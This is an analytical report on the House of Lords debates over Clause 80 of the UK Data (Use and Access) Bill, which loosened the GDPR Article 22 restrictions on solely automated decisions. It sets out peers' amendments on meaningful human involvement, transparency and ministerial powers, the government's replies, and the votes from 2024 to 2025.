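# Peers' amendments on automated decision-making in the UK Data (Use and Access) Bill

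## The old rule on automated decisions and the plan to replace it

The Data (Use and Access) Bill covered UK data policy from digital identity checks to a national map of underground pipes. The Labour government introduced it in the House of Lords on 23 October 2024. Clause 80 dealt with automated decision-making, in which a computer system makes decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan or reject a job application, without meaningful human involvement. Existing law allowed organisations to make serious decisions this way in only three situations. Clause 80 would allow such decisions generally, subject to safeguards, and keep a tighter rule mainly for sensitive data.

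Several members of the Lords (peers) thought this went too far. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, led the opposition. Baroness Kidron, a crossbencher (a peer with no party) known for her work on children's online safety, had joined him in opposing an earlier version of the clause. The Conservative Lord Holmes called Clause 80 one of the Bill's more controversial elements. Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, the minister in charge of the Bill, had signed amendments to the earlier version with Clement-Jones while in opposition, eight months before she opened the first Lords debate on the Bill.

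### Article 22

The UK GDPR is the version of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation that the UK kept after leaving the EU. Most of its duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. Article 22 gave people a right "not to be subject to" decisions "based solely on automated processing" that had a legal effect on them or affected them in a similarly significant way. The text, which the law firm Fieldfisher reproduces in *Article 22*, expressly included profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's characteristics or likely behaviour. Freshfields, another law firm, gives an online loan decision and a recruitment aptitude test as typical cases.

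A controller could still take such a decision if it was necessary for a contract with the person, if the law required or authorised it, or if the person had given explicit consent. UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Explanatory Notes* (2024), the government departments' commentary on the Bill, lists these three exceptions. Even then, the person could contest the decision and have a human review it.

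Article 22 was worded as an individual right, but lawyers and officials read it as a restriction on controllers. Under that reading, controllers had to comply even if nobody complained, so the article also protected people who did not know about the right.

Article 22 covered only "solely" automated decisions, but it had no test of how much a person had to do before a decision stopped being solely automated. A company could therefore have an employee approve whatever the system produced and argue that the article no longer applied. Clement-Jones and the government both saw this problem, but ministers wanted to replace the article, while he wanted to widen it to cover partly automated decisions. He told the Lords this in December 2023, according to *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill*, a summary of the debate by the campaign group Connected by Data.

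### What Clause 80 would put in its place

Clause 80, as printed in UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]*, substitutes four new articles, 22A to 22D.

Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one taken with "no meaningful human involvement". A significant decision is one with a legal or similarly significant effect, which is the old threshold. The article does not define "meaningful" and only requires considering, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. If a bank clerk confirms a credit system's recommendation in a few seconds, with no authority to examine the basis for it, that probably would not count as meaningful involvement. But the article sets no minimum time, level of authority or rate of overruling that would settle the point.

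Article 22B keeps a restriction for special category data, which covers sensitive information such as health, ethnic origin, religious belief and political opinion. A controller may not fully automate a significant decision based even partly on such data unless one of two conditions is met. The first is that the person has explicitly consented to the use of all the personal data involved. The second is that the processing serves a substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law.

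The same article also bars controllers from relying on "recognised legitimate interests" to take solely automated significant decisions, whatever the type of data. This new legal basis, created elsewhere in the Bill for purposes such as national security, emergencies and crime prevention, does not require controllers to weigh their own interests against the person's.

Outside those two cases the old restriction disappears. *Data Use and Access Bill 2024* (2024), by the children's online rights charity 5Rights Foundation, describes the change as a move from a general prohibition to one covering only special category data. That is right except that it leaves out the bar on recognised legitimate interests. The special categories do not include income, postcode, nationality, sex or shopping history. For decisions based on data like these, Freshfields expects businesses to rely much more on ordinary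 "legitimate interests", a legal basis that does not require consent.

In exchange, Article 22C requires safeguards for every solely automated significant decision, whether or not it uses sensitive data. The controller must have measures in place that:

- give the person information about such decisions taken in relation to them;
- enable the person to make representations;
- enable the person to obtain human intervention;
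- enable the person to contest the decision.

All four safeguards apply after the decision is made. Article 22C sets no deadline for telling someone about a decision and does not specify what they must be told. The safeguards also do not apply where human involvement was meaningful, however heavily the human relied on the machine. "Meaningful" is undefined, yet it determines whether the Article 22B restriction applies and whether the person affected gets any of the four safeguards. Neither the restriction nor the safeguards cover predominantly automated decisions, in which a human takes part but the system does most of the work.

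Article 22D lets the Secretary of State, the cabinet minister responsible, make regulations (law that a minister makes under powers in an Act). The minister may use them to declare whether particular cases have meaningful human involvement, and whether particular kinds of decision have a similarly significant effect. The minister may also add safeguards, supplement the four in Article 22C, or declare that a particular measure does not satisfy them, but may not amend Article 22C itself. Both Houses must approve the regulations, under the affirmative procedure. According to UK Parliament's Explanatory Notes, the reason for these powers is that technology and social expectations keep changing.

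Clause 80 makes similar changes for the police and other law enforcement bodies, but its rules cover only decisions that have an adverse effect. These bodies may withhold the safeguards, for instance to avoid tipping off a suspect, if they reconsider the decision with meaningful human involvement as soon as reasonably practicable. The test for the intelligence services is looser. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them.

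### Clause 14 and the debate of March 2024

Most of this came from the previous, Conservative government, which consulted on data reform in 2021, received close to 3,000 responses, and introduced the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill (DPDI Bill). Clause 14 of that bill also replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. The bill reached the Lords in December 2023.

A bill goes through each House in stages. In the Lords, First Reading is a formality and Second Reading is a debate on the whole bill. Peers then go through the text line by line at committee stage. Both data bills had this stage in Grand Committee, which sits away from the main Chamber, is open to any peer and holds no votes. The committee stops for ten minutes when the Chamber votes, as the chair explained at a sitting recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Debate* (2024), a website's republication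 of the official record. Because a single objection can block an amendment in Grand Committee, most amendments there are probing, meaning that a peer tables one to get an explanation or a promise from the minister, then withdraws it. Contested votes come at Report stage, back in the Chamber. After Third Reading the bill goes to the other House, and the two must agree on the text.

The Grand Committee last debated Clause 14 on 27 March 2024 (Parallel Parliament, *Grand Committee*, 2024). Clement-Jones began with the powers the clause would give ministers. He recalled the algorithm that graded A-levels, the English school-leaving exams, during the pandemic (he dated it to 2021, but it was 2020). If that happened again, he said, a minister could use Clause 14 to make regulations declaring that such grading had no "similarly significant effect". He was right about the power, though both Houses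 would have had to approve its use. His amendments would have allowed ministers to bring more decisions within the protections but not to remove any.

Jones, speaking for Labour, concentrated on the safeguards. Clause 14 allowed regulations "adding or varying" them. The department had told the Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee, which examines the powers that bills give ministers, that this could not weaken anyone's protection. Neither the committee nor Jones was convinced. She argued that "vary" could mean weakening the safeguards as well as strengthening them. Her Amendment 58, which Clement-Jones also signed, would have forbidden any regulations whose effect was to "reduce the protections afforded by Article 22C". UK Parliament's *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill Third Marshalled List of Amendments* contains its wording and a matching amendment for the police.

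Two more of the amendments they both signed went further than the safeguards in Clause 14. Amendment 59 set out ten principles for technology at work that ministers would have had to take into account when making regulations. One was that workers should always have access to human review and a written explanation wherever an algorithmic system might significantly affect them, even if the decision was not solely automated. Amendment 74 would have required public bodies to publish records of their algorithmic tools under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, an existing government scheme. Clement-Jones and the Conservative Lord Kamall gave notice to delete Clause 14, but Jones did not sign it.

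Kidron made the more basic objection that the Bill took away the right not to face an automated decision, and that safeguards do not amount to a right. She added that ministers would not have needed a special rule for sensitive data if the general safeguards were adequate. That inference is weak, because data protection law treats sensitive data more strictly throughout. Her practical point was better. She said a system can draw important conclusions about someone from their neighbourhood, shopping, searches or step count without using special category data, and asked how that person would use their rights.

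Viscount Camrose, the Conservative minister, denied that Clause 14 loosened anything. He said the Bill prescribed less about process and focused on outcomes, which would encourage organisations to take responsibility for results instead of following a routine. Baroness Harding, from his own party, could not see how being less prescriptive would strengthen safeguards. Jones asked where these outcomes were written down, and Camrose conceded there was no single list. He made a stronger case when he pointed to other law, since controllers already had to tell people about solely automated decision-making and the logic involved, and equality, employment and human rights law would still apply.

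Clement-Jones also overstated his case when he said that the change would allow solely automated decisions in employment, "which you cannot do in the EU". The EU's version of Article 22 has the same exceptions as the UK's, including one for decisions necessary to enter into a contract, so it restricts automated hiring without banning it.

Camrose replied to Jones's amendment that ministers could not remove any safeguard written into the Bill, but this did not address her complaint that safeguards could be diluted. Pressed again, he accepted that varying the safeguards risked weakening them, said this was not the intention, and promised to keep looking for a way to meet the concern. Clement-Jones withdrew his lead amendment, the others were not put to a vote, and Clause 14 stayed in the Bill with two technical government changes.

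### What Labour changed, and why it kept the clause

The DPDI Bill fell when the Prime Minister called a general election for 4 July 2024. Labour won and introduced its own bill in October. Llewellyn and Hewson, two lawyers who compared the bills in *The Data Use and Access Bill (Part 3)*, found that the new government had dropped most of the cuts to organisations' wider duties. The new bill kept the existing requirements for data protection officers, full records of data use and formal impact assessments for high-risk processing, but it also kept the DPDI Bill's relaxation of Article 22.

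Labour rewrote the power that Jones had attacked, removing the word "varying" and adding a ban on amending Article 22C. This gave her most of what Amendment 58 had sought. The powers that had worried Clement-Jones kept their two-way wording. A minister therefore could not rewrite the four safeguards but could, with Parliament's approval, declare that a class of decisions involved meaningful human involvement, which would exempt it from them. The new Bill left out the workplace principles and the duty to publish algorithmic records, both proposed in amendments Jones had signed.

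Jones gave the government's reasons at Second Reading on 19 November 2024 (Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Debate* (2024)). She said Article 22 left organisations unsure when they could take solely automated decisions and which safeguards applied, and that some resorted to "hollow attempts at token human involvement" to get round the rule. The Bill, she said, would state the safeguards plainly and make clear that human involvement had to be meaningful to count. She also argued that the duties Labour had restored gave greater confidence in automated decisions than the Conservative bill had offered. The government also had an economic aim. It forecast that the Bill as a whole would generate £10 billion over ten years, although Jones gave no separate figure for Clause 80. In the earlier bill's impact assessment, Clement-Jones had found only about £7.3 million of compliance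 savings under AI and machine learning, out of a claimed £295 million.

The technology trade association techUK agreed with her. In its *Briefing on automated decision making in the Data Use and Access Bill*, it argued that most automated decisions carry low risk, and gave service personalisation, faster logins and initial credit checks as examples. Only the credit checks offer much support for reform. Personalised services and faster logins rarely have legal or similarly significant effects, so Article 22 would seldom have restricted them.

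The argument that the change would make the law clearer is stronger. A lender using ordinary financial data would no longer have to work out whether an automated refusal was "necessary" for a contract. With that restriction gone, it would also have less reason to employ someone just to approve automated decisions without reviewing them. Some incentive would remain, because an organisation whose decisions are treated as having meaningful human involvement still avoids the duty to inform people and hear their challenges. Where it is unclear whether human involvement is enough, Clause 80 moves the uncertainty from the old exceptions to the word "meaningful". Peers directed many of their amendments at that word when the Bill went into Grand Committee in December.

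## The amendments in Grand Committee and the government's replies, November and December 2024

Peers first raised objections to Clause 80 at Second Reading on 19 November 2024. Lord Markham, who opened for the Conservatives, supported the government on automated decisions, though he thought Parliament might also put some uses of AI on a statutory footing, according to Hansard's *Second Reading* (2024). Kidron complained that Labour had kept proposals it had fought in opposition and left out amendments it had supported. Lord Knight, a Labour peer, said that people hired, managed or fired by an automated system may get only a general account of how it works, when they need to know what in their own profile produced the result. Lord Thomas of Cwmgiedd, a crossbencher and former Lord Chief Justice, also wanted people to understand why a machine had decided against them, and to have some right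 to human intervention.

Clement-Jones already had a private member's bill before the House. Such bills are introduced without government backing and rarely become law. He had introduced his on 9 September to regulate algorithms in the public sector, with compulsory impact assessments and transparency standards, according to Hansard's *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill [HL]* (2024). The Lords debated it on Friday 13 December. Computer Weekly reported that the government had "reservations" because it thought its own data reforms and the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) already dealt with the problem. The bill went on to the Commons and was still there in September 2025, according to UK Parliament's *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill [HL]*.

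The Grand Committee reached Clause 80 the following Monday, 16 December. Clement-Jones pointed out that ministers had relied on the GDPR the previous Friday to show that people were safe from public-sector algorithms, while their Bill was weakening Article 22 of the GDPR.

### Who counts as a human reviewer

He began with Amendment 110, which Knight also signed. According to UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Third Marshalled List of Amendments*, human involvement would be meaningful only if the reviewer had the necessary competence and training, the authority to alter the decision, and an "analytical understanding of the data". Jones had tabled the same test for the DPDI Bill, and Hansard records Lord Holmes telling her that she was meeting the "Ghost of Amendments Past" that Christmas.

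Amendment 110 concerned the person who takes part before a decision is final, while Holmes's Amendment 123B dealt with whoever reviews an automated decision afterwards. Amendment 123B would have required controllers to give reviewers adequate training and the authority to correct the decision. Camrose, now speaking for the opposition, proposed something similar in Amendment 118. He presented it as a general rule, but it would have changed only the part of Clause 80 that deals with law enforcement, so it would not have applied to banks or employers.

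Jones agreed that reviewers should be competent and able to correct a wrong outcome. She saw no need to specify their qualifications, because the regulator, the ICO, already had guidance on human review and would update it. On Amendment 110, she said the Bill already ruled out a "tick-box exercise". Clement-Jones asked whether the definition of meaningful human involvement was in the Bill or would come later in regulations, and she said it was already there. The Bill used the phrase but did not include the test that the amendment would have added.

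Viscount Colville, a crossbencher, described a Dutch case in which Uber had dismissed drivers after its system flagged them for fraud. Uber's staff had played some part, but the court called it little more than a "purely symbolic act" and noted that Uber had not made clear what qualifications or knowledge those staff had. It therefore applied Article 22. The ruling supports Jones's position, since the court disregarded token review even though Article 22 did not contain the word "meaningful". It also supports Amendment 110, because the court had to consider the reviewers' qualifications anyway, and with a list in the statute companies would have known in advance what they had to show.

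The legal charity Public Law Project later made the same point to MPs. Its *written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee* lists the ways a review can fail: the reviewer may not understand the system, may lack the power or time to overrule it, or may defer to it out of habit, which researchers call automation bias. The charity recommended putting Jones's old wording in the Act as a minimum that regulations could not lower.

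The charity also objected to Jones's statement in committee that the new provisions would ensure that "people's futures are not being decided by an automated machine". It was right to object, since Clause 80 generally allows fully automated decisions that involve no special category data.

### "Solely" or "predominantly"

Amendment 114, from Clement-Jones, Kidron and Knight, would have changed one word in Article 22C so that the four safeguards covered "predominantly" automated decisions. Kidron said this would stop controllers from adding trivial human elements to escape their duties. Delli Santi (2024), in *Data Use and Access Bill*, had told peers before Second Reading that the campaign organisation Open Rights Group wanted the rights in Article 22 to cover partly automated decisions too.

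Jones replied that predominantly automated decisions "will already include meaningful human involvement" and so did not need the extra safeguards. Clement-Jones disagreed, because he thought a decision with no meaningful human involvement could properly be called predominantly automated. Camrose agreed with Jones. He praised the "binary elegance" of a rule that classes a decision as either solely automated or not, and said degrees of automation would only complicate it. He added that everything then depended on a robust test of human input.

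Suppose a lender refuses credit to three people. Its system rejects Ann's application without any employee looking at it. A clerk approves Ben's refusal in a few seconds and has no power to change it. An experienced underwriter who can overrule the system, and sometimes does, reads Cara's file but usually follows the system's score. If the clerk's involvement is not meaningful, Ann's and Ben's refusals already count as solely automated under Article 22A, so both applicants get the safeguards. The amendment would have extended those safeguards to Cara.

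Kidron's example of trivial human involvement was therefore a poor argument for the amendment, because it describes a case like Ben's. On Clement-Jones's reading of "predominantly", the new word would not have covered anyone else. But Jones's reply does not settle Cara's case. The underwriter's involvement is meaningful, so Article 22C gives Cara no right to learn what part the score played, to comment on it or to contest the result. Jones assumed that a competent person who usually agrees with the machine is enough protection. She did not address automation bias, which is a reason to doubt this.

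The amendment would also have helped people in Ben's position, since they would not have had to prove that the clerk's review was a formality. But it would have created a new boundary, between mostly automated decisions and decisions in which software merely helps, without defining it. The gap in protection may also be narrower than it looks. Public Law Project cites the *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score could itself be a solely automated decision if the lender relied on it heavily enough. UK courts do not have to follow that ruling, but if they did, some people like Cara would already have the safeguards.

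Jones gave the same answer to Amendment 113, from Thomas and Clement-Jones, although that amendment did not concern the word "predominantly". It would have removed the reference to special category data from Article 22B, so that the restriction on solely automated decisions applied to all personal data. Thomas said he wanted to keep the broader protection of the old law, but his wording would have been stricter than that law. Article 22B accepts contractual necessity only alongside a substantial public interest, so an ordinary lender would usually have needed explicit consent. This amendment came closest to restoring Article 22, but Jones discussed neither its wider scope nor its stricter conditions.

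### The minister's power to decide what is meaningful

Camrose tabled Amendment 115A to delete the Article 22D power to declare which cases have meaningful human involvement, although he had been the minister when the DPDI Bill proposed the same power. He also tabled Amendment 114A to remove a cross-reference. He warned of "mission creep and micromanagement" and preferred ministerial guidance, which would leave the judgement to controllers and, in a dispute, to the courts.

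Colville signed 115A for a different reason. He feared that a minister would set the standard too low, for instance by declaring that checks like Uber's were sufficient. British drivers would then lose a protection that drivers in the EU still had. Public Law Project raised a similar worry about the companion power over what counts as a significant decision. If a computer suspended someone's benefits while officials investigated a possible fraud, a minister could declare that this interim step was not significant enough for the safeguards to apply.

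Jones defended the powers by citing the pace of technological change, as the Explanatory Notes do, and listed the limits on them. Ministers would have to consult the Information Commissioner, consider factors such as people's rights and the needs of children, act rationally, and obtain the approval of both Houses. The duty to act rationally would allow a court to strike down regulations that treated an obviously empty check as meaningful. Parliamentary approval is a weaker limit. Neither House can normally amend regulations, and the Commons has not rejected any since 1979, according to a Hansard Society finding quoted by delli Santi (2025) in *DUA Bill*. Jones also said that 115A would have deleted the new rules for the police and intelligence services, leaving the law for those bodies out of line with the UK GDPR.

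Clement-Jones and Knight offered a compromise in Amendment 123. It would have given the Secretary of State six months from the Act to define meaningful human involvement jointly with the ICO, or explain why no definition was needed. Clement-Jones told the committee that the ICO would take the lead, but the amendment's text put the duty on the Secretary of State.

Jones called the amendment unnecessary because the Secretary of State could already use regulations to describe what was or was not meaningful human involvement. When Clement-Jones challenged this, she said the Secretary of State "does not define meaningful human involvement" and that it was best judged case by case, with the help of ICO guidance. He called that "splitting hairs". Her distinction has some basis, since Article 22D provides for rulings on particular kinds of case and does not require a general definition. But for an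 organisation whose system falls within such a ruling, the ruling has the same effect as a definition. Knight asked how an organisation could judge its own system before any ruling or guidance existed, when it might later be held responsible for getting the answer wrong. Jones said ICO guidance would clarify some of this and offered to write.

Two Lords committees had already criticised ministerial powers in the Bill, but the evidence that they meant Clause 80 is weak. The Constitution Committee wrote in its *3rd Report* (2024), published on 15 November, that it was "not satisfied that the case has been sufficiently made" for leaving the powers in "these clauses" to secondary legislation, as quoted by delli Santi. Delli Santi uses this against the Bill's powers generally and asks MPs to reject Clause 80, among others, but does not show that the committee meant that clause. The Delegated Powers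 and Regulatory Reform Committee's *9th Report* (2024) followed on 28 November. According to Public Law Project, the committee found powers inappropriate in Clause 70, on the legal grounds for using data, and Clause 71, on the purposes for which organisations may reuse it, and recommended removing those powers. The charity criticises the powers in Clause 80 at length in the same document but does not cite the committee against them, which suggests that the committee had not objected to them.

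### Reasons for the person affected

Lord Lucas, a Conservative, argued that the person affected by a decision has the strongest interest in checking it. He gave the example of his daughter's friends, who were receiving hundreds of unexplained rejections for first jobs. His Amendment 115 would have required controllers to tell people that a decision was automated, how the system had reached it and how far any human had been involved. He expected this to be easy because he assumed that any good system could give the reasons for its decisions. That is too optimistic about complex models, because even their developers often cannot trace a result to clear reasons.

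Holmes's more practical Amendment 123A let a controller explain a result either by saying which parts of someone's data had probably influenced it or by giving a counterfactual, a change in the data that would have produced a better outcome. A rejected borrower might learn, for example, that the system would have approved a smaller loan. The explanation had to be free, in plain language and good enough to support a challenge.

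Like Camrose in March, Jones pointed to the information that the UK GDPR already required controllers to give, and said Clause 80 added information about the decisions themselves. Holmes asked whether a notification was the same as a personalised response. Jones thought so, because each person would receive an individual notice rather than having to find one on a website.

A notice can be sent directly to someone without explaining their result, because Article 22C does not require reasons for individual decisions. Public Law Project thought a controller might satisfy the article with general text in an obscure privacy notice, an outcome Jones ruled out. It added that the Bill would repeal section 14 of the Data Protection Act 2018, which was clearer about notification. Section 14 required written notice as soon as reasonably practicable, but only for decisions that the law required or authorised,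 so it never applied to most private lenders and employers. Lucas told Jones he had studied Clause 80 and could not find the safeguards she described. He asked her to use a job application as an example and show him, clause by clause, what response the applicant could expect. She agreed to write to him.

### Discrimination and public-sector algorithms

Amendment 112 would have prohibited any decision based on data processing that breached the Equality Act 2010, the main law against discrimination. Jones answered that controllers already had to obey that Act. They did, so the amendment would mainly have changed enforcement, by making such a breach also a matter for the data protection regulator.

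The government had acknowledged in its impact assessment that wider use of full automation brought a risk of discrimination, and it expected the remaining restriction on special category data to reduce that risk. Public Law Project disagreed because ordinary data can stand in for a sensitive characteristic. Equality law also protects some characteristics, such as age, that fall outside the special categories.

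Colville gave an example from the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs the benefits system. People waiting for their first payment of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, can apply for an advance, and the department uses a machine-learning model to look for fraud in the applications. Its own analysis found that the model was more likely to refer some groups wrongly than others, for every protected characteristic examined, including age, marital status and disability. The department saw no "immediate concerns of discrimination". Colville said nobody outside the department could check that, because it had published so little about the model.

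This is good evidence for transparency, but it is less relevant to Clause 80. The model refers cases, and Public Law Project notes that the department cites human involvement as a key safeguard in its automated fraud detection. If that involvement is meaningful, the resulting decisions fall outside Clause 80's restriction and safeguards, and claimants would need another way to find out about the model.

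Amendments 119 to 122 would have provided several:

| Amendment | What public bodies would have had to do |
|---|---|
| 119 | Publish records of their algorithmic tools under the ATRS, with exemptions for matters such as crime and national security |
| 120 | Assess a system's risks, including bias, before using it, with independent scrutiny, and publish the result |
| 121 | Complete a transparency record before using or buying a system, and publish it within 30 days |
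| 122 | List systems on a public register, explain individual decisions, and monitor and audit the results |

Colville, who led on 119, said it merely allowed ministers to make the ATRS compulsory if progress stayed slow, but its text said that they "must" do so. His evidence of slow progress was that the 16 largest ministerial departments and the tax authority had been due to publish their first records by the end of July 2024, yet only eight records had appeared. Through freedom of information requests and tip-offs, Public Law Project had found at least 74 areas in which public bodies used automated decision-making. The first phase did not cover every public body, so the difference does not mean that 66 records were overdue, but it does show how much a researcher could find that the official register left out. Colville added that in Canada a requirement without statutory force had produced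 21 disclosures by May 2024, while the government there was using more than 300 systems.

Jones replied that the ATRS was already mandatory for government departments and their arm's-length bodies, and that a team seeking money for a relevant tool had to commit to publishing a record before it received the funds. She promised more records soon, and the government published 14 the next day, according to her letter to Camrose (Jones, 2025, *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill*). By Colville's count, that nearly tripled the total. Publishing the records was a better answer than any assurance, but it did not address the amendment's wider scope. Amendment 119 covered everyone exercising a public function, including councils and police forces, and a later government could not have dropped the duty without changing the law.

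### Work, and the attempt to remove the clause

Amendment 123C, which Clement-Jones added on 13 December, called for a government report within 12 months on how automated decisions and AI affect workers. The report would have to include recommendations on telling workers about such systems and giving them some control over data about them (UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Amendments* (2024)). Clement-Jones hoped this would lead to compulsory assessments by private employers. Knight wanted those assessments to cover pay, contracts, health and access to jobs, and to continue while a system was in use. He noted that even techUK, which supported the Bill, treated employment decisions as higher risk. Jones thought such rules fit better in employment law, since data protection law sets general principles for every context. She said the government would return to the subject through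 its Employment Rights Bill.

Clement-Jones also opposed Clause 80 as a whole, saying it "will not wash". Thomas supported him and called the weakening of Article 22 a retrograde step. Clement-Jones mainly argued that the clause reversed the burden, because people would have to scrutinise and contest decisions that the old law had often prevented. He was especially troubled that the police could make an automated decision about someone in secret. He complained that the Bill did not specify what should happen if a later human review found the decision wrong. A duty to reconsider implies correcting mistakes, but the person might never know that a mistake had been made.

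Clement-Jones listed nine organisations that shared his view, among them Liberty, Privacy International and the Ada Lovelace Institute, and read from a letter to the Secretary of State that Open Rights Group had co-ordinated. *Letter to Peter Kyle* had signatories from trade unions, universities and campaigns on policing, welfare and disability rights. They accepted that AI had benefits but objected to people having to "prove their innocence when machines get it wrong". Clement-Jones dated the letter to 6 September, which cannot be right, because the Bill it discusses did not yet exist. Open Rights Group's copy, *ADM joint letter* (2024), dates from December.

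Kidron asked whether the government would at least accept specific protections for children, but Jones did not answer her directly. The government did not accept Camrose's remaining amendments either. His Amendment 111 contained five AI principles from a Conservative white paper, which Jones said data protection law already captured. Amendments 116 and 117, on guidance about consent and a ban on consent by children, applied only to law enforcement, where Jones said consent is rarely the basis for using data.

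Clement-Jones told Jones that "great gaps" remained and that she would need to send a very full letter before Report. He withdrew Amendment 110, peers did not move the others, from 111 to 123C, and the committee agreed to Clause 80 unchanged. Jones's letter to Camrose on 6 January 2025 answered questions about the private member's bill and repeated that a competent person with authority to correct the outcome should carry out any human intervention. She did not work through the job application that Lucas had asked about.

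## The Report stage vote and the promise of a code, January to June 2025

Report stage began on 21 January 2025 in the Chamber, where peers could force votes. That day they defeated the government by 205 to 159 on an amendment from Lord Lucas about the personal data that public bodies collect, according to Church in Parliament's *Votes* (2025). They reached Clause 80 later, shortly before nine in the evening. Lord Vallance, a minister at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, replied for the government.

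Eleven amendments concerned the clause, and most of them repeated proposals from Grand Committee under new numbers. Their effects, taken from UK Parliament's *Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved on Report* (2025), were these:

| Amendment | Lead peer | What it would have done |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | Camrose | Make AI used in automated decisions "have due regard" for five principles |
| 27 | Kidron | Bar automated significant decisions about children unless in their best interests |
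| 28 | Clement-Jones | Extend the safeguards to "predominantly" automated decisions |
| 29 | Clement-Jones | Remove the minister's power to say when human involvement is meaningful |
| 30 | Kidron | Stop under-18s consenting to automated decisions based on sensitive data |
| 31 | Camrose | Require guidance on how to obtain explicit consent |
| 32 | Camrose | Require "a human with sufficient competency and authority" to intervene |
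| 33 | Clement-Jones | Delete Clause 80 |
| 34 | Clement-Jones | Make public bodies register, explain, monitor and audit their systems |
| 35 | Freeman | Add to Amendment 34 a duty to publish how well each system works |
| 36 | Clement-Jones | Require a definition of meaningful human involvement within six months, or reasons for not having one |

Amendments 30 to 32 applied only to law enforcement, although Camrose argued for 31 by saying that clear guidance would spare businesses litigation. Clement-Jones did not bring back the proposal to make the ATRS compulsory.

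### The vote on five AI principles

Camrose took the principles in Amendment 26 from the Conservative white paper he had used in December. They covered safe and secure systems, openness about how a system works, fairness, accountability, and people's ability to challenge a result and have it corrected. The government was planning an AI bill, but he understood that it would deal mainly with the largest AI laboratories. For most other uses of AI, he said, Clause 80 might be the only AI-specific law in the country. He argued that an organisation could obey the data protection principles and still breach the AI ones. He preferred principles to detailed rules because rules written for today's language models might soon seem as dated as rules for Betamax cassettes.

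Vallance agreed with the principles but did not want them in this Bill. Data protection law applies one set of principles whatever technology an organisation uses, and he thought a separate set for AI could confuse people about how the existing ones apply to everything else. He also said he could not see which cases would satisfy one set and breach the other. Camrose offered no example in reply, though he needed one because fairness, transparency, security and accountability are already data protection principles.

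Clement-Jones expressed "some bafflement" about the amendment. He hoped the principles would become the first clause of an AI bill, but he suspected that data protection law already covered them and feared "a very confused regulator". Camrose told the House that the duty would fall on controllers and on processors, the organisations that handle data for them, but the amendment's text put it on "the AI programme", and software cannot owe a legal duty.

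The House rejected Amendment 26 by 112 votes to 79. According to UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025), the official division record, 70 Conservatives voted for it, along with Kidron, Freeman, two other crossbenchers, the Bishop of Manchester and four peers from smaller parties. Against it were 109 Labour peers, one crossbencher and two peers with no affiliation. No Liberal Democrats are recorded as voting. Their votes could have made up the margin of 33 if enough of them were still present at half past nine.

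The only division on Clause 80 that day was on whether to add general principles to it. The vote is a poor guide to what peers thought of the clause, because they did not vote on the narrower restriction, the word "solely" or the minister's powers, and the clause's leading opponent did not support the amendment that went to a vote.

### Publishing how well systems perform

Baroness Freeman, a crossbencher who had been responsible for algorithmic decision-support tools, thought the public should know whether such tools work. Her Amendment 35 would have required public bodies to evaluate the "efficacy" of each system in the setting where they used it, publish the results, and repeat the process every year. She chose "efficacy" because accuracy is hard to define for some systems. She wanted to know, for instance, whether a system reaches the same result as a human assessor 95% of the time or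 60%, and whether it does better for some groups than for others.

Freeman had read the transparency records that the government published in December, and gave two examples, which appear in Parallel Parliament's text of the debate. The Department for Business and Trade's record for its Find Exporters algorithm mentioned Brier scoring and other tests but gave no results. A Brier score is the average squared difference between the probabilities a system predicted and what then happened. Zero is perfect, and predicting 50% every time scores 0.25. Without the score, readers cannot tell how accurate the algorithm's predictions were. The record also linked to pages on GitHub, a site where developers share code, but Freeman could not open them.

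Her other example was a trial in Cambridgeshire of an outside supplier's object-detection system. The record cited the supplier's own test data, with an average precision of 43.5% in a "testing environment". Average precision reflects both how many of a system's detections are correct and how many of the objects it finds, so the figure does not mean that the system was right 43.5% of the time. It is also little help in predicting how well the system would work in Cambridgeshire. Freeman accepted that the trial might still produce better data.

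As she described them, neither tool makes a decision as serious as refusing someone a benefit, so the examples are evidence of poor reporting, not of harm. They support her case for compulsory publication because Jones had told peers to wait for these records. Kidron backed her, saying she had seen many products work in clinical conditions and then fail in real life.

Amendments 34 and 35 would have reached well beyond Clause 80, covering any technology that "either assists or replaces" human judgement, including the DWP's fraud model, even though it only refers cases to staff. This breadth was also a weakness, because public bodies would have had to publish a yearly evaluation of many minor tools. The text also had no exemptions for crime or national security like those in December's Amendment 119.

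Vallance admitted that the new records were "not yet in the state in which we would wish them to be". He pointed to *A Blueprint for Modern Digital Government*, a plan that ministers had laid before Parliament that morning. Under the plan, a new digital centre would offer departments a service to test models before release. Freeman asked whether the results would have to be public. Vallance said there was a requirement, referred to the general principle of transparency, and then said he expected the government to publish as much as it could. His answer committed the government to less than the duty she had proposed. Testing before release also cannot show how a system performs after a year of real cases.

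### Vallance's account of meaningful involvement

Colville asked the minister to put on record what would make human involvement meaningful. He asked whether the person would need the competence to understand how the system had reached its decision and the authority to respond to it.

Vallance said the answer depended on context, so the Bill did not prescribe one. But he endorsed the ICO's existing interpretation, which requires a person to actively review the decision before it takes effect and be free to change it. He said that adding the word "meaningful" to the law did not change that interpretation, but would stop organisations using a cursory check to argue that a decision was not solely automated.

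Jones had been less specific in December. On Vallance's account, the clerk who approves Ben's loan refusal with no power to change it is not meaningfully involved, and neither is a manager who looks at the refusal only after Ben has received it. A clerk who has the power but spends five seconds on each file is a harder case, because Vallance did not explain how much scrutiny makes a review active. He also did not require the reviewer to understand the data, as December's Amendment 110 would have done. He mentioned competence only when rejecting Amendment 32, which concerned people who reconsider a decision afterwards, and said ICO guidance already required them to have "authority and competence".

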